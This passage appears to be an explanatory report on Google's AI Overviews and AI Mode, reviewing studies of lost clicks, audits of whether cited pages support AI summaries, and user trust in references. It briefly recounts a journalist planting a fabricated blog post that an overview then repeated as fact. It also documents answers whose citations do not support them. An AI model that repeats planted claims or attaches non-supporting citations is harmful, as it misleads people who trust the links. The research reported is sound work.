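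Even so, the study cannot show that the summaries made people click less, as Chapekis and colleagues acknowledge. The model accounts for how people worded their searches but not for what they wanted. Google is more likely to show a summary to someone asking how long to boil an egg than to someone typing an airline's name to reach its website, and the person asking about the egg might have stopped at the results page anyway. When Gleason and colleagues matched similar searches with and without answer boxes, they found that such differences can be large.

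Google raised a different objection, telling reporters that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic", according to the trade publication PPC Land. It added that it sends billions of clicks to websites every day and had not seen a significant drop in the total. The panel was designed to be representative of US adults, so the claim that its searches were skewed needs evidence, which Google could supply from its own records. As in the dispute over zero-click searches, total clicks can hold steady while clicks per search fall.

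How much of a summary people read is less certain. In a study described by PPC Land, Kevin Indig and Eric van Buskirk watched 70 people carry out eight search tasks. Most participants (88 percent) clicked "show more" to expand a shortened summary, but the median participant scrolled through only 30 percent of the text. If that is typical, many people who open no source also don't finish the summary, and could miss a warning near the end.

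### What happens when the summary disappears

To establish cause, Agarwal and Sen randomly assigned who would see the summaries. In January 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and to have been active online in the previous 20 days. Each installed a browser extension that recorded searches, clicks and scrolling for two weeks. Data collection ended on 10 February.

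The extension changed nothing for 396 of the 1,065 participants. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. Over 95 percent of people in the first two groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have altered their behaviour to suit the researchers.

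The extension also recorded when an overview would have appeared for the group that could not see them. This let Agarwal and Sen compare the same kind of search with and without an overview. They published their first results in April and revised them in June. The revised clicks and zero-click rates below come from PPC Land, and the percentages appear in the abstract of Agarwal (2026), *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*.

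| Searches that trigger an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden | Effect of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites per search, April version | 0.38 | 0.61 | 38% fewer |
| Clicks to outside sites per search, June version | 0.37 | 0.62 | 39.8% fewer |
| Searches without such a click, April version | 72% | 54% | 33% more |
| Searches without such a click, June version | 73% | 54% | 34.5% more |

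The percentages in the last column use the page without an overview as the baseline. With the overview page as the baseline, hiding the overviews raised clicks by about two thirds and cut zero-click searches by about a quarter. The revised zero-click rate was 19 percentage points higher when people saw the overview.

When a search did not trigger an overview, the extension had nothing to remove, and the two groups clicked about equally often. This makes it unlikely that the groups differed in some other way. Clicks on advertisements did not change noticeably. Over the two weeks, people whose overviews were hidden made about 7.6 more visits to outside sites from the affected searches than people in the ordinary group, who made 16.

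The reduction came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than four fifths of them. People clicked 0.32 times per search when an overview was at the top, compared with 0.60 when the extension hid it. Overviews lower down made no measurable difference. But Google chose the positions, so the searches with overviews at the top may have differed from those with overviews lower down. In the students' experiments of the 2000s, the top link attracted clicks partly because it was at the top, and an overview now usually occupies that place.

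About two fifths of the clicks lost to overviews at the top of the page would have gone to the first ordinary result. Some of those visitors would have accepted what they found there without checking it elsewhere, so for them the overview replaced one unchecked source with another. The rest of the lost clicks matter more for comparing sources, because people who go past the first result are more likely to see a second account.

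Overviews reduced clicking more among participants over 37 than among younger ones, and more among people who were comfortable with AI tools. Men and women responded similarly. In the June version, the effect was clear for searches for information, which made up 71 percent of searches. For searches aimed at reaching a particular site or buying something, Agarwal and Sen could not distinguish the effect from zero.

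### What users gained or lost

Google's 2025 explainer claims that people who use overviews search more, are more satisfied with their results, and spend longer on the sites they do visit. The experiment tests all three claims.

Agarwal and Sen found no clear difference in the number of searches. The average person in the ordinary group made 98 searches in two weeks, and people without overviews made about five fewer. The margin of error allowed a difference of more than ten in either direction, so a modest increase of the kind Google describes remains possible.

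The June revision found no difference between the groups in the quality of visits, measured by how often people used the back button to return to Google, how often they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything further, and how long they stayed. Overviews therefore seem to have also replaced visits in which people would have stayed to read. If they had mainly spared people pointless visits, the remaining visits should have looked better than those in the other group. When people no longer make the visits in which they would have stayed to read, publishers lose readers and income, and people miss errors they might have spotted by reading on.

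Satisfaction didn't change either. Both groups rated Google about 4 out of 5 overall and gave nearly identical scores for the quality of information and the ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert traffic from publishers without a measurable improvement for users.

Their survey supports that conclusion, but people who were equally satisfied after opening fewer pages may have saved themselves some work. A rating of two weeks of searching might also miss a few seconds saved on each question. The experiment did not measure whether either group ended up with more correct answers, which would be the best evidence on whether the transfer of checking had helped or harmed them.

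Many people in the group sent to AI Mode uninstalled the extension or got round it, some by installing another extension that forced Google to show plain web links. Those who stayed clicked on outside sites an average of 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 in the ordinary group when all searches are counted. Their overall satisfaction was 1.14 points lower on the five-point scale.

People who disliked AI Mode were probably the most likely to leave, so the average participant may have been even less satisfied than these scores suggest. Clicks are also hard to compare, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, which would tend to make clicks per search look higher than they were. For these reasons, they treat this part of the study as exploratory.

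These people had not chosen AI Mode and could not easily switch back when they only wanted to reach a website, so their reaction doesn't show how people feel when they open AI Mode for a question that suits it. But the workarounds show that some users still wanted a list of links enough to go to some trouble to get one.

The experiment covered two weeks of searches on computers by Prolific users, but it is still the strongest evidence that AI Overviews themselves reduce clicking. Google has since changed how links appear in overviews, as *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) describes, so the size of the effect may also have changed.

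### When people open the cited sources

Google users seem to rarely open the sources cited in overviews, though doing so would let them check answers even as they click fewer of the ordinary results. In an article about their experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside overviews accounted for about 8 percent of all clicks. Pew's figure of 1 percent of visits also suggests that citations replace few of the lost clicks.

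A different pattern appeared when The Washington Post put AI answers on its own search page. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed an experiment the newspaper ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024, before it launched the feature publicly. The newspaper randomly assigned 37,561 readers when they first searched its site. Of these, 26,639 saw the usual list of articles, and 10,922 saw an AI answer, with links to up to five articles from the newspaper's archive, above the same kind of list.

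With AI answers, the share of searches that led the reader to open a cited article rose by 14 percentage points, while the share that led to an article from the ordinary results fell by 21 points. Overall, the share that led directly to any article fell by about 7 points. Clicks on cited articles were bound to rise because readers without AI answers had no citations to open. Lee and colleagues also counted an article as a cited source if an AI answer had cited it earlier in the session, even if the reader might have reached it through the ordinary results. Some of the 14-point rise may therefore come from clicks on ordinary results that were counted as clicks on citations.

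Readers with AI answers opened 18 percent fewer articles per search but searched 29 percent more often, so they still opened about 6 percent more articles per reader (0.82 × 1.29 ≈ 1.06). After a search, they were 11 percentage points more likely to search again without opening an article. About 21 percent of searches ended the session in both groups, whereas in Pew's data sessions ended more often after a summary.

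Lee and colleagues estimate that readers consumed 82 percent more information overall, but that figure counts every AI answer that appeared on the screen, whether or not anyone read it. The 6 percent increase in article reading is better evidence that people went on to look at sources.

Several things probably explain why the Post's readers behaved differently from Google's users. People who search a newspaper's site have chosen to be there, and many want an article to read, while people who ask Google a question often want one fact. The newspaper also benefits whenever a reader opens another of its articles, and extra searches keep people within its archive. On Google, as Lee and colleagues point out, extra searches may keep people on the search service without bringing publishers more readers.

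A reader who opened a cited Post article could see whether the AI answer had omitted or misreported anything. But every article came from the same newspaper, so comparing them would be unlikely to reveal its journalists' mistakes. Google's overviews cite many publishers, which gives users a better chance to find an independent account, though they seldom take it.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the newspaper's results. The experiment took place around a US presidential election, when people may have been unusually keen to read on. The two groups also differed slightly before their first search, and chance doesn't easily explain the differences, though adjusting for them left the estimates nearly unchanged.

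Chat assistants such as ChatGPT pose a similar problem, because they write the answer and attach references to it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to question nine of these assistants and assess the accuracy of each answer. The researchers gave no instructions about the references, so that the students would decide for themselves whether to check them.

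In most of the assistants, users could preview a source by holding the cursor over its reference. A preview quickly shows who is behind a claim, but rarely whether the claim is right. The students previewed sources more often than they opened them, but both rates were below 25 percent on every assistant. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 percent for previews and 12 percent for clicks. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5.

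Twelve students are too few to give a reliable rate for the public, and cursor movements miss people who read the name of a source on the screen. But these students had an explicit reason to check and references in front of them, and they still tended to judge an answer by whether it sounded plausible. A student might know enough to do that well for some questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. But the students also accepted answers without checking when they used Qwen, the assistant whose references the researchers had rated least accurate.

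## Whether the cited pages support the summaries

Few people open the sources cited in an AI Overview, so most never find out whether those pages support the summary. Several research teams have checked, and their main results differ widely, partly because they counted different things.

A cited statement may be incorrect, the cited page may not support it, or the page may be unreliable. Each of these problems can occur without the others. Suppose the woman who takes warfarin asks Google for the usual adult limit on paracetamol, which is 4 grams a day.

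| What fails | Limit given in the overview | What the cited page contains |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5 grams | A good hospital's advice, with a misprint that gives 5 grams |
| Support | 4 grams | A good hospital's advice on warfarin, with no limit for paracetamol |
| Reliability | 4 grams | An anonymous forum post that happens to give 4 grams |

If she opened the page, she would soon notice a missing limit, and she would probably be wary of a forum post. But she would believe the misprint unless she compared the page with another.

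### More accurate answers with weaker support

The AI start-up Oumi carried out the best-known audit of AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. The Times article appeared in April 2026 and also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. Oumi used 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built to test AI models. It ran them in October 2025, when Google's overviews relied on Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3. One AI model judged whether each overview answered the question correctly, and another, which Oumi had built for the purpose, judged whether the cited sources supported each sentence.

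Accuracy rose from 85 to 91 percent. But according to the article, the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37 to 56 percent. On those figures, the share of all answers that were correct and fully supported fell from 54 percent (0.85 × 0.63) to 40 percent (0.91 × 0.44).

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) gives the company's own account, which differs slightly. It reports 37 and 56 percent as shares of all overviews, not just the correct ones, based on the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews and citations in both rounds. Of these overviews, 52 percent were correct and fully supported in October and 38 percent in February. Because the sample is small, this 14-point fall has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. A larger set of 1,609 questions gives a firmer estimate of 39 percent for Gemini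 3 alone.

An overview could fail Oumi's test of support even if its main answer was easy to confirm, because the test covered every sentence and one unsupported aside was enough to fail. The test of correctness covered only the question asked. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the right age at death for the baseball pitcher Dick Drago but the wrong date.

One possible reason a more accurate model would have weaker citations is that it can answer many questions from its training, and the system then attaches links that only partly match. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study by van Dort and Heuss that makes this plausible. They examined the internal workings of a model that answers from retrieved pages, and found that whether it cited a passage was separable from whether the statement came from that passage.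 Longer answers could also explain the weaker citations, because each extra sentence is another claim that the cited page might not support.

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and does not reflect what people search for. It prefers its own version of the test, which has about a quarter of the questions, with fact-checked answers. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3 percent on the two versions. Errors in the answer key would affect only the accuracy figures, because Oumi did not need the key to compare a sentence with a source.

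The objection about the choice of questions is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model failed in a preliminary test, so they are harder than usual. The Times's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour therefore looks too high. It also seems to apply the 9 percent error rate to all of Google's searches, more than 5 trillion a year, although many of them produce no overview. If overviews appeared for 18 percent of searches, as Pew found in 2025, the same calculation would give about 9 million an hour, without adjusting for the easier questions people usually ask.

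Oumi's use of one AI model to judge another also leaves room for error. Webb reports that staff checked the support judgements for 25 accurate overviews by hand and found no false positives and about 3 percent false negatives. The sample is small, and Oumi sells tools for building such models. The Decoder points out that the audit does not show whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary results.

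### Checking one claim at a time

Xu and colleagues also tested how well overviews match their sources, using the 7,583 overviews from their trending searches. An AI model split the overviews into single factual claims and compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages, producing 98,020 verdicts.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*, as a cited page confirms |
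| Supported in looser terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m., a time that a cited page gives for 2025 |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, though a cited page explains that it only loops around it |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024, or in 2023 according to another cited page |
| Not in any cited page | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS, which no cited page mentions |

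The last three rows make up the 11.0 percent of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. In 4.1 percent, a cited page contradicted the claim or the pages conflicted. A reader who opened the right page could catch many of these errors. Claims missing from the sources are harder to catch, because the reader would have to check every cited page, typically eight, to be sure none contained the claim.

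Two people rechecked 100 of the AI model's verdicts and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had been too lenient. The 11.0 percent figure could still be too high, because the researchers did not collect pages from Facebook, YouTube and similar platforms. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather forecasts also inflated the rate, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

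Other choices lowered the unsupported share. The 2026 Oscars claim counted as supported even though the time came from the previous year's ceremony. If Xu and colleagues had rejected all such loosely supported claims, the unsupported share would have been 15.4 percent.

Overviews also change from one day to the next. Xu and colleagues compared overviews for the same search on different dates and found identical wording in 0.06 percent of pairs and identical sets of sources in 0.24 percent. Someone who returns the next day to check a claim may therefore find that the overview no longer contains the sentence or cites the same page.

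### Why the audits give such different rates

The 11 percent and 56 percent figures differ mostly because Xu and colleagues counted individual claims, while Oumi counted whole overviews. An overview with 13 claims, about the average in Xu and colleagues' sample, is not fully supported if even one claim lacks support. When Xu and colleagues counted whole overviews, they found that only 41.9 percent were fully supported, which is close to the 39 percent that Oumi found were both fully supported and correct.

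Researchers also confuse the share of responses with the share of statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, who found that 50 to 90 percent of responses from seven AI models were not fully supported by their sources. Xu and colleagues cite the same range as a share of statements, which makes the models look much worse. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of statements were unsupported.

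Differences in counting do not fully explain the results, because the studies also differ on single claims. Oumi found that 67 percent were supported, while Xu and colleagues found 89 percent. Oumi's overviews had only about three claims each. If 89 percent of those claims had been supported, and claims failed independently, about 70 percent of the overviews would have been fully supported (0.89³ ≈ 0.70). The two studies' similar results for whole overviews are therefore partly a coincidence.

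A third audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), found a wider gap. It used HallOumi, an Oumi model, to check 3,474 overviews on medical questions. The cited text supported 47.1 percent of the 12,175 statements with a direct citation that could be checked. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Support was hardly better for high-risk questions (46.4 percent) than for low-risk ones (45.0 percent).

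| Audit | Searches | Where the checker looked for support | Claims supported | Overviews fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb, for Oumi | Hard factual questions | Passages that the links pointed to | 67% | 39% (and correct) |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of all the cited pages | 89.0% | 41.9% |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Medical questions | Text cited for that statement | 47.1% | – |

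Subject matter seems unlikely to explain the difference, because Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8 percent of claims about health, though those claims came from only 74 overviews. The difference probably depends more on where the checker looked for support. Oumi would reject a sentence if its support was elsewhere on the cited page. Xu and colleagues would accept a claim if any page cited in the overview contained it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. The AI models that did the checking may also have differed in strictness, and nobody seems to have run two of them on the same overviews.

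The rate that matters to a reader depends on how much she is willing to check. The stricter tests are closer to the experience of the woman with the sore back if she opens one link beside one sentence, but Xu and colleagues' figure is the better guide if she reads all eight pages. On either test, an overview is more likely than not to contain something the checker could not confirm.

### Whether overviews cite better websites

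A cited page can support a claim even when the page itself is false. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist, published a blog post that named him the winner of a hot-dog-eating championship he had made up. A day later, he asked Google for the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, and it listed him first based on that result. Google told the Times that most examples of this kind involve searches people wouldn't do.

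Two large studies disagree about how often overviews rely on poor websites. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared the websites cited in overviews with those in the ordinary results, using more than 11,000 searches in up to 243 countries during 2024 and 2025. It used credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news and information sites. Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones. But the ratings covered only about a fifth of the websites, and the study combined the medium and low grades into one "low" category.

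Xu and colleagues found the opposite in the United States in spring 2026. They scored websites from 0 to 1 with a measure that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. The measure covered 60 percent of the links in overviews and 49 percent of those on the first page of results. Overall, the overviews' sources averaged 0.732 and the first-page links 0.611, but the comparison changed when the researchers looked only at the links near the top.

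| Ordinary links included | Average for overview sources | Average for ordinary links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The whole first page is an odd standard of comparison. It held about 32 links on average, and half of them led to social media, video sites and forums, but such sites supplied only 14 percent of the overviews' sources. Aral and colleagues probably compared overviews with a shorter list. They collected results through SerpApi, a commercial service, and Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, got nine or ten ordinary links per search from the same service.

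Differences in the rating scale do not settle the disagreement between the two studies. When Xu and colleagues repeated their whole-page comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, the overviews still scored higher. With a measure based on how news sites link to one another, they found no clear difference. The studies also covered different countries, dates and types of search, and Google may have changed how it chooses sources in the time between them.

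People mostly click near the top of the search results, so the first few links are the fairest comparison for a typical user. Overviews cite sites of about the same quality as those links, or slightly worse. The nearly 30 percent of cited websites that were missing from the first page were no worse than the rest, scoring 0.757 against 0.724.

Citing better sources would not necessarily make overviews more faithful to them. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sources was largely independent of whether they supported the claims. In one example from the Times, Google's overview stated that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the Hall's own website, which lists him as a member.

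### The same question in different systems

Huang and colleagues asked how much the answer depends on the system that writes it. They used 11,000 real Google searches, spread evenly over 11 topics, to compare ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews, Perplexity, and an OpenAI model with and without web search.

AI Overviews and ordinary Google Search shared 68 percent of the 100 websites that each cited most often, but the OpenAI model with search shared only about 25 percent with either. It cited encyclopedias and news agencies more often and almost never cited social media. Comparing two assistants may therefore give a user a more independent second opinion than scrolling from an overview to the links below it. However, all of these systems cited Wikipedia more than any other site, so two assistants could still agree because they drew on the same article.

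An overview also links to more sources than shaped it. For a sample of the searches, the researchers used a language model to estimate how well each cited page supported the statements in the answer. In AI Overviews, pages from social media and forums scored 22 percentage points below the average for the sources cited with them. Long pages scored higher than short ones, but much of that difference arose because the method scored each page by its best-matching passage, which gave long pages more chances to match.

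Answers based on web searches also contained fewer cautious words. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5 percent of the text from the OpenAI model without search, 1.5 percent with search, and 1.0 percent in AI Overviews. Huang and colleagues describe this as removing doubt while preserving confidence, which is a little too strong, because words such as "always" and "definitely" also fell from 1.0 percent in the OpenAI model without search to 0.5 percent in AI Overviews. Some of the difference must also reflect the two companies' house styles. Huang and colleagues did not compare the caution in each answer with the caution in its sources, so they can't show that the answers were more confident than they should have been.

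### What a link does for people who don't open it

A link may change how much people trust the text beside it, even if they never open it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read text from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. Some saw no references, and the rest were randomly shown either accurate references or ones that were invented, broken or otherwise invalid.

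People trusted the text more and were more willing to share it when it had references. False references had as large an effect as genuine ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. When the researchers looked at the nine topics separately, the effect was clear for only three (inflation, civilian oversight of police, and jobs replaced by AI), so it may be weak for questions about health.

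References also prompted some checking. People who saw them clicked more and spent longer on the page than people who saw the same AI text without them. On average, participants trusted the same information less when the researchers labelled it as AI-generated than when they presented it as ordinary search results, although this difference did not hold up in one robustness test.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Each person's answers came with zero, one or five citation links. Some people got relevant links, while others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with random links more than answers with none, but less than answers with relevant links. They trusted answers with five links no more than answers with one.

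Participants could see where a link led by holding the cursor over it, and the researchers counted this as a check. Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had links, or just under 10 percent. When they checked answers with random links, they rated them 7.55 out of 10 on average, close to the 7.73 for answers without links. This suggests that even a quick look can keep a bad link from raising people's trust in an answer. But participants chose which answers to check, and they may have checked the ones they already doubted.

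The random links were probably easy to spot because their web addresses were about unrelated subjects. A plausible address on the right subject is harder to judge without opening the page, which may be why Li and Aral's participants trusted false references as much as genuine ones. Most of the unsupported claims in the audits of AI Overviews have these plausible links, because Google's system usually cites real pages about the topic.

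*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in an AI system's answers. People who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on the system, though they still sometimes relied on it when they should not have.

A reader who doesn't open a link could still reasonably treat it as some evidence for the claim if links usually accompanied supported claims and rarely accompanied unsupported ones. The audits provide only limited grounds for assuming this. Without opening the link, she can learn who published the cited page, which Goldman's novice would find useful, but not whether the publisher agrees with the claim.

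Li and Aral also tried to help readers judge answers more directly, by highlighting passages according to how sure the AI system was of them. The highlighting reduced trust, even when it marked confident passages as well as doubtful ones. A company that wants people to trust its answers therefore has a commercial reason to show links rather than signs of doubt, even when the links don't support the text.

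## Search that answers first, and the partial return of links, 2025 to 2026

An AI Overview appears above the ordinary results, so a user who doubts it can keep scrolling and open a link. In AI Mode, Google's conversational search, an AI-written answer is the main result. The user can reply, and each reply brings another answer.

Google released AI Mode in March 2025 as an experiment for some of its paying subscribers. It opened AI Mode to everyone in the United States on 20 May and added more than 40 countries in October, according to PPC Land.

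For some questions, this format has an advantage over a list of links. The woman who takes warfarin could mention her dose, then add that she has already taken paracetamol for a week, and the answer could take both into account, as a pharmacist would. But to check the answer, she has to open one of its links or leave AI Mode for the ordinary results. According to an NPR report published by the Boston broadcaster GBH, a chatbot is likely to give only a few links with its summary, while a web search returns many pages of them.

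### From the overview into AI Mode

On 19 May 2026, Google announced a new search box, which its *A new era for AI Search* calls the biggest upgrade to the box in over 25 years. The box grows as people type, accepts images, files and videos, and suggests ways to phrase a question. Google said it made the change because people's curiosity doesn't always fit into keywords. 9to5Google's *Google gets 'intelligent' Search box redesign, information agents, mini apps, & more* (2026) describes new shortcuts under the box, including one to AI Mode. *Google's 'New Era for AI Search' May Threaten Democracy* (Silva, 2026) explains that anyone who typed a question and pressed Enter still got a more traditional results page.

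The suggestions could affect what people find out, because the wording of a question can change the answer. The woman with the sore back is more likely to get the warning she needs if the new box suggests asking about taking paracetamol every day, and she may miss it if the box suggests a vaguer question. Google hasn't published evidence on which kind of suggestion is more common.

In the same announcement, Google said that users worldwide, on phones and computers, could now type a follow-up question into an overview and continue in AI Mode, which kept the context. Someone who would otherwise have searched again and seen a second page of links now gets a second AI answer. Google wrote that the links become more relevant as the conversation goes on, but gave no figures.

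Liz Reid, who oversees search at Google, told NPR that people had begun to ask longer questions in more natural language. She also said this helps Google show better advertisements, because it can tell from a conversation when someone has moved from researching to buying. Carolina Milanesi, a technology analyst, expected people to feel less in control of which answer they take. Sarah T. Roberts, who directs a research centre on the internet at UCLA, thought AI would make search harder to understand, but said users had never been able to understand how Google ranks results.

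Google announced those changes, but outsiders discovered the next two. In late August, Chris Long, co-founder of the marketing agency Nectiv, noticed that some overviews were opening at full length, with a box labelled "Ask anything" that led to AI Mode. Until then, the box had appeared only after users clicked "Show more". Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, found that this happened on a computer with every request for a definition, but not on a phone. Many of these overviews filled the browser window, so Kerns had to scroll to reach the ordinary links.

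A full-length overview can also help a reader, because a warning near the end is no longer hidden behind a button. The benefit is probably small, since most people in Indig and van Buskirk's study clicked "show more" anyway and then read little of the text. The harm may be small too, since few people need a second source for a definition, but it would be larger if Google did the same for medical questions.

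On 21 September, Gagan Ghotra posted a video of a test in which links at the bottom of an overview looked normal but opened AI Mode. Schwartz (2026) reported the test the next day in *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages*, without any explanation from Google. A user who clicked one expecting a website would get another AI answer and have to look for a source again from there. Researchers who count clicks would have to separate these links from the rest, because a click on one doesn't mean the user opened a source.

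### More links inside the answers

Between December 2025 and October 2026, Google also made several changes that gave links more space. The "Web" filter, which comes closest to the old results page, remained available throughout.

In December 2025, Google announced a wider test of Web Guide, which uses a version of Gemini to sort links into groups that each cover part of a question. Search Engine Land's *Google updates links in AI Mode and expands Web Guide test* reports that Web Guide runs several related searches at once, as AI Mode does. The system does more of the source selection, but people still open the pages and compare them. For someone asking about paracetamol and warfarin, a group of pages on long-term use might make the missing condition easier to spot than a plain ranking would.

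On 6 May, less than two weeks before the new search box, Budaraju announced five changes to the links in AI Mode and overviews. Google began to put more links beside the text they related to. On computers, holding the cursor over a link would show the name of the website or the title of the page. Links to forum posts began to show the name of the author or community, and Google labelled links to publications a user subscribed to. It also added suggestions for further reading at the end of many answers.

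Google added the previews because people may hesitate to click if they don't know where a link leads. The previews could also help with checking. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, a quick preview seemed to keep irrelevant links from raising people's trust. A link beside a sentence also saves the reader from searching eight pages for one claim, but only if the linked page supports the sentence, and the audits of overviews suggest it often doesn't.

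On 15 October, Google announced another round in Budaraju (2026), *More ways to connect with the web from Search*. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*, lists the main changes:

- more links within AI answers, some of them nearer the top
- one or two links to the "right web page" for some searches
- rows of recent news articles in more countries and languages
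- a more prominent design for links to related articles

These links make sources easier to reach, because a user who reads only the first lines of an answer is more likely to see one. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Google adds more inline links across AI Search* that some of the changes covered only one of the two products. Google was also testing links from the names of publishers and video creators in AI Mode, but these opened a profile page on Google before the publisher's or creator's own site.

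Google said that the number of people using Preferred Sources, which lets them choose outlets to see more often, had grown more than sevenfold, but Schwartz's list doesn't include the starting number. Preferred Sources and the subscription labels make it easier for readers to consult an outlet whose track record they already know, which Goldman's novice would value. They do less to help her find an independent account that disagrees with that outlet.

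It is unclear whether any of these links led people to open more sources. Google reported in May that people were significantly more likely to click links labelled as their subscriptions, but gave no percentage. In an earlier post, *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews*, Google wrote that links within overviews were sending more traffic to publishers, presumably compared with overviews that had fewer links. Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that an overview with better links could still send people to fewer websites than a page with no overview.

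Schwartz thought the efforts to increase clicks were failing, but he did not have the data to show it. Google gives website owners reports on how their pages perform in AI answers, but the reports don't include click counts. When he asked for those counts, Google replied that it was still working out with website owners which information would help them most.

### Tests that removed AI Mode

In early November 2026, Schwartz reported that Google had removed the AI Mode button from its homepage in some cases. About ten days later, Glenn Gabe, who tracks changes to Google Search, found a results page with no AI Mode tab and an overview with no "Ask anything" box. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again*, could not reproduce this, so Google was evidently testing the change on some users.

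Some observers suspected that Google was measuring how much it would earn without AI Mode, because advertisements there earn less than in ordinary search. Schwartz thought it might equally be one of Google's many tests that hide a feature from some users. Google's reason is unknown. People in the test had fewer ways to move from an overview into a conversation, but they still saw the overview above the links.

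Later that month, Reid told the podcast FOMO Sapiens that "people don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI*). This probably describes the plan Google already had rather than a retreat after the tests, because Reid had told NPR almost the same thing in May, when she was introducing the new search box.

Reid saw little use for a whole web page that tells people the time zone in Japan, but she thought people who love fashion would still want to read fashion blogs. Her distinction depends on whether people enjoy the reading or only want the result. By that standard, the question about paracetamol belongs with the time zone. The woman with the sore back isn't reading for pleasure, but she has far more reason to look at a second source than someone who wants to know the time in Tokyo.

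### Whether the change runs only one way

In May and October, Google put more links into its AI answers and made them easier to identify, so the period from AI Mode's launch to the September test was not part of a steady removal of links. The November tests also removed routes into AI Mode that Google had been promoting for months.

However, most of the links came back inside AI answers. A user who opens one has already read the system's account of what the page contains, and the system chose which pages to link. To start from a list of links, people had to select the "Web" filter or use Web Guide, which was still a test in December 2025. None of the changes Google announced in 2026 moved ordinary links back above the overview for everyone.

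Some changes have made it easier for users to get from an AI answer to a source, and others have made it harder. Search has moved mostly toward putting the AI answer first, and the November tests didn't change that. The order matters for checking because someone who opens a page to confirm an answer may look only for the sentence that confirms it, and is less likely to notice a condition the answer left out than someone who compares several pages first. This is a plausible guess about how people read, but none of the experiments on overviews tested it.

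The reversals also show that commercial pressure can favour links. Publishers want visits, and if AI Mode earns less from advertising, Google has a reason to keep people on the ordinary results page. But these pressures don't depend on whether anyone checks an answer, and they could change. Reid's remarks in May suggest that Google expects conversations to improve its advertisements.

### Why AI Mode has a billion monthly users

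Google announced in May 2026 that AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users and that queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. Four such quarters would mean more than a sixteenfold increase, although from a small base, because the first users were subscribers trying an experiment. Google didn't explain in the announcement what counts as a user. Someone who opened AI Mode once by accident could count the same in the monthly total as someone who relied on it daily.

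Some of this growth must come from people choosing to use AI Mode. According to Silva, the average query there is three times as long as a traditional one, and people increasingly use it to plan and brainstorm, which suggests that they choose it for questions that suit a conversation. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, by contrast, the people who avoided AI Mode had been sent there for every search.

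Silva also warns that users often enter AI Mode by default. But by her own description, pressing Enter in the search box brought up ordinary results, and AI Mode took a separate click. "Default" better describes the follow-up box, which takes anyone who continues from an overview into AI Mode. That path went live worldwide on the day Google announced the billion users, so it can't account for them, and neither can the expanded overviews of August or the links of September. These changes could well raise later counts, so those counts will be weaker evidence of what people prefer.

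Google could bring a new feature to so many people so quickly because it has roughly 90 percent of the global search market, by Silva's estimate. People who dislike AI Mode can ignore it, but those who dislike the whole page have to change search engines, and few do. Competition from chat assistants may have pushed Google to build AI Mode.

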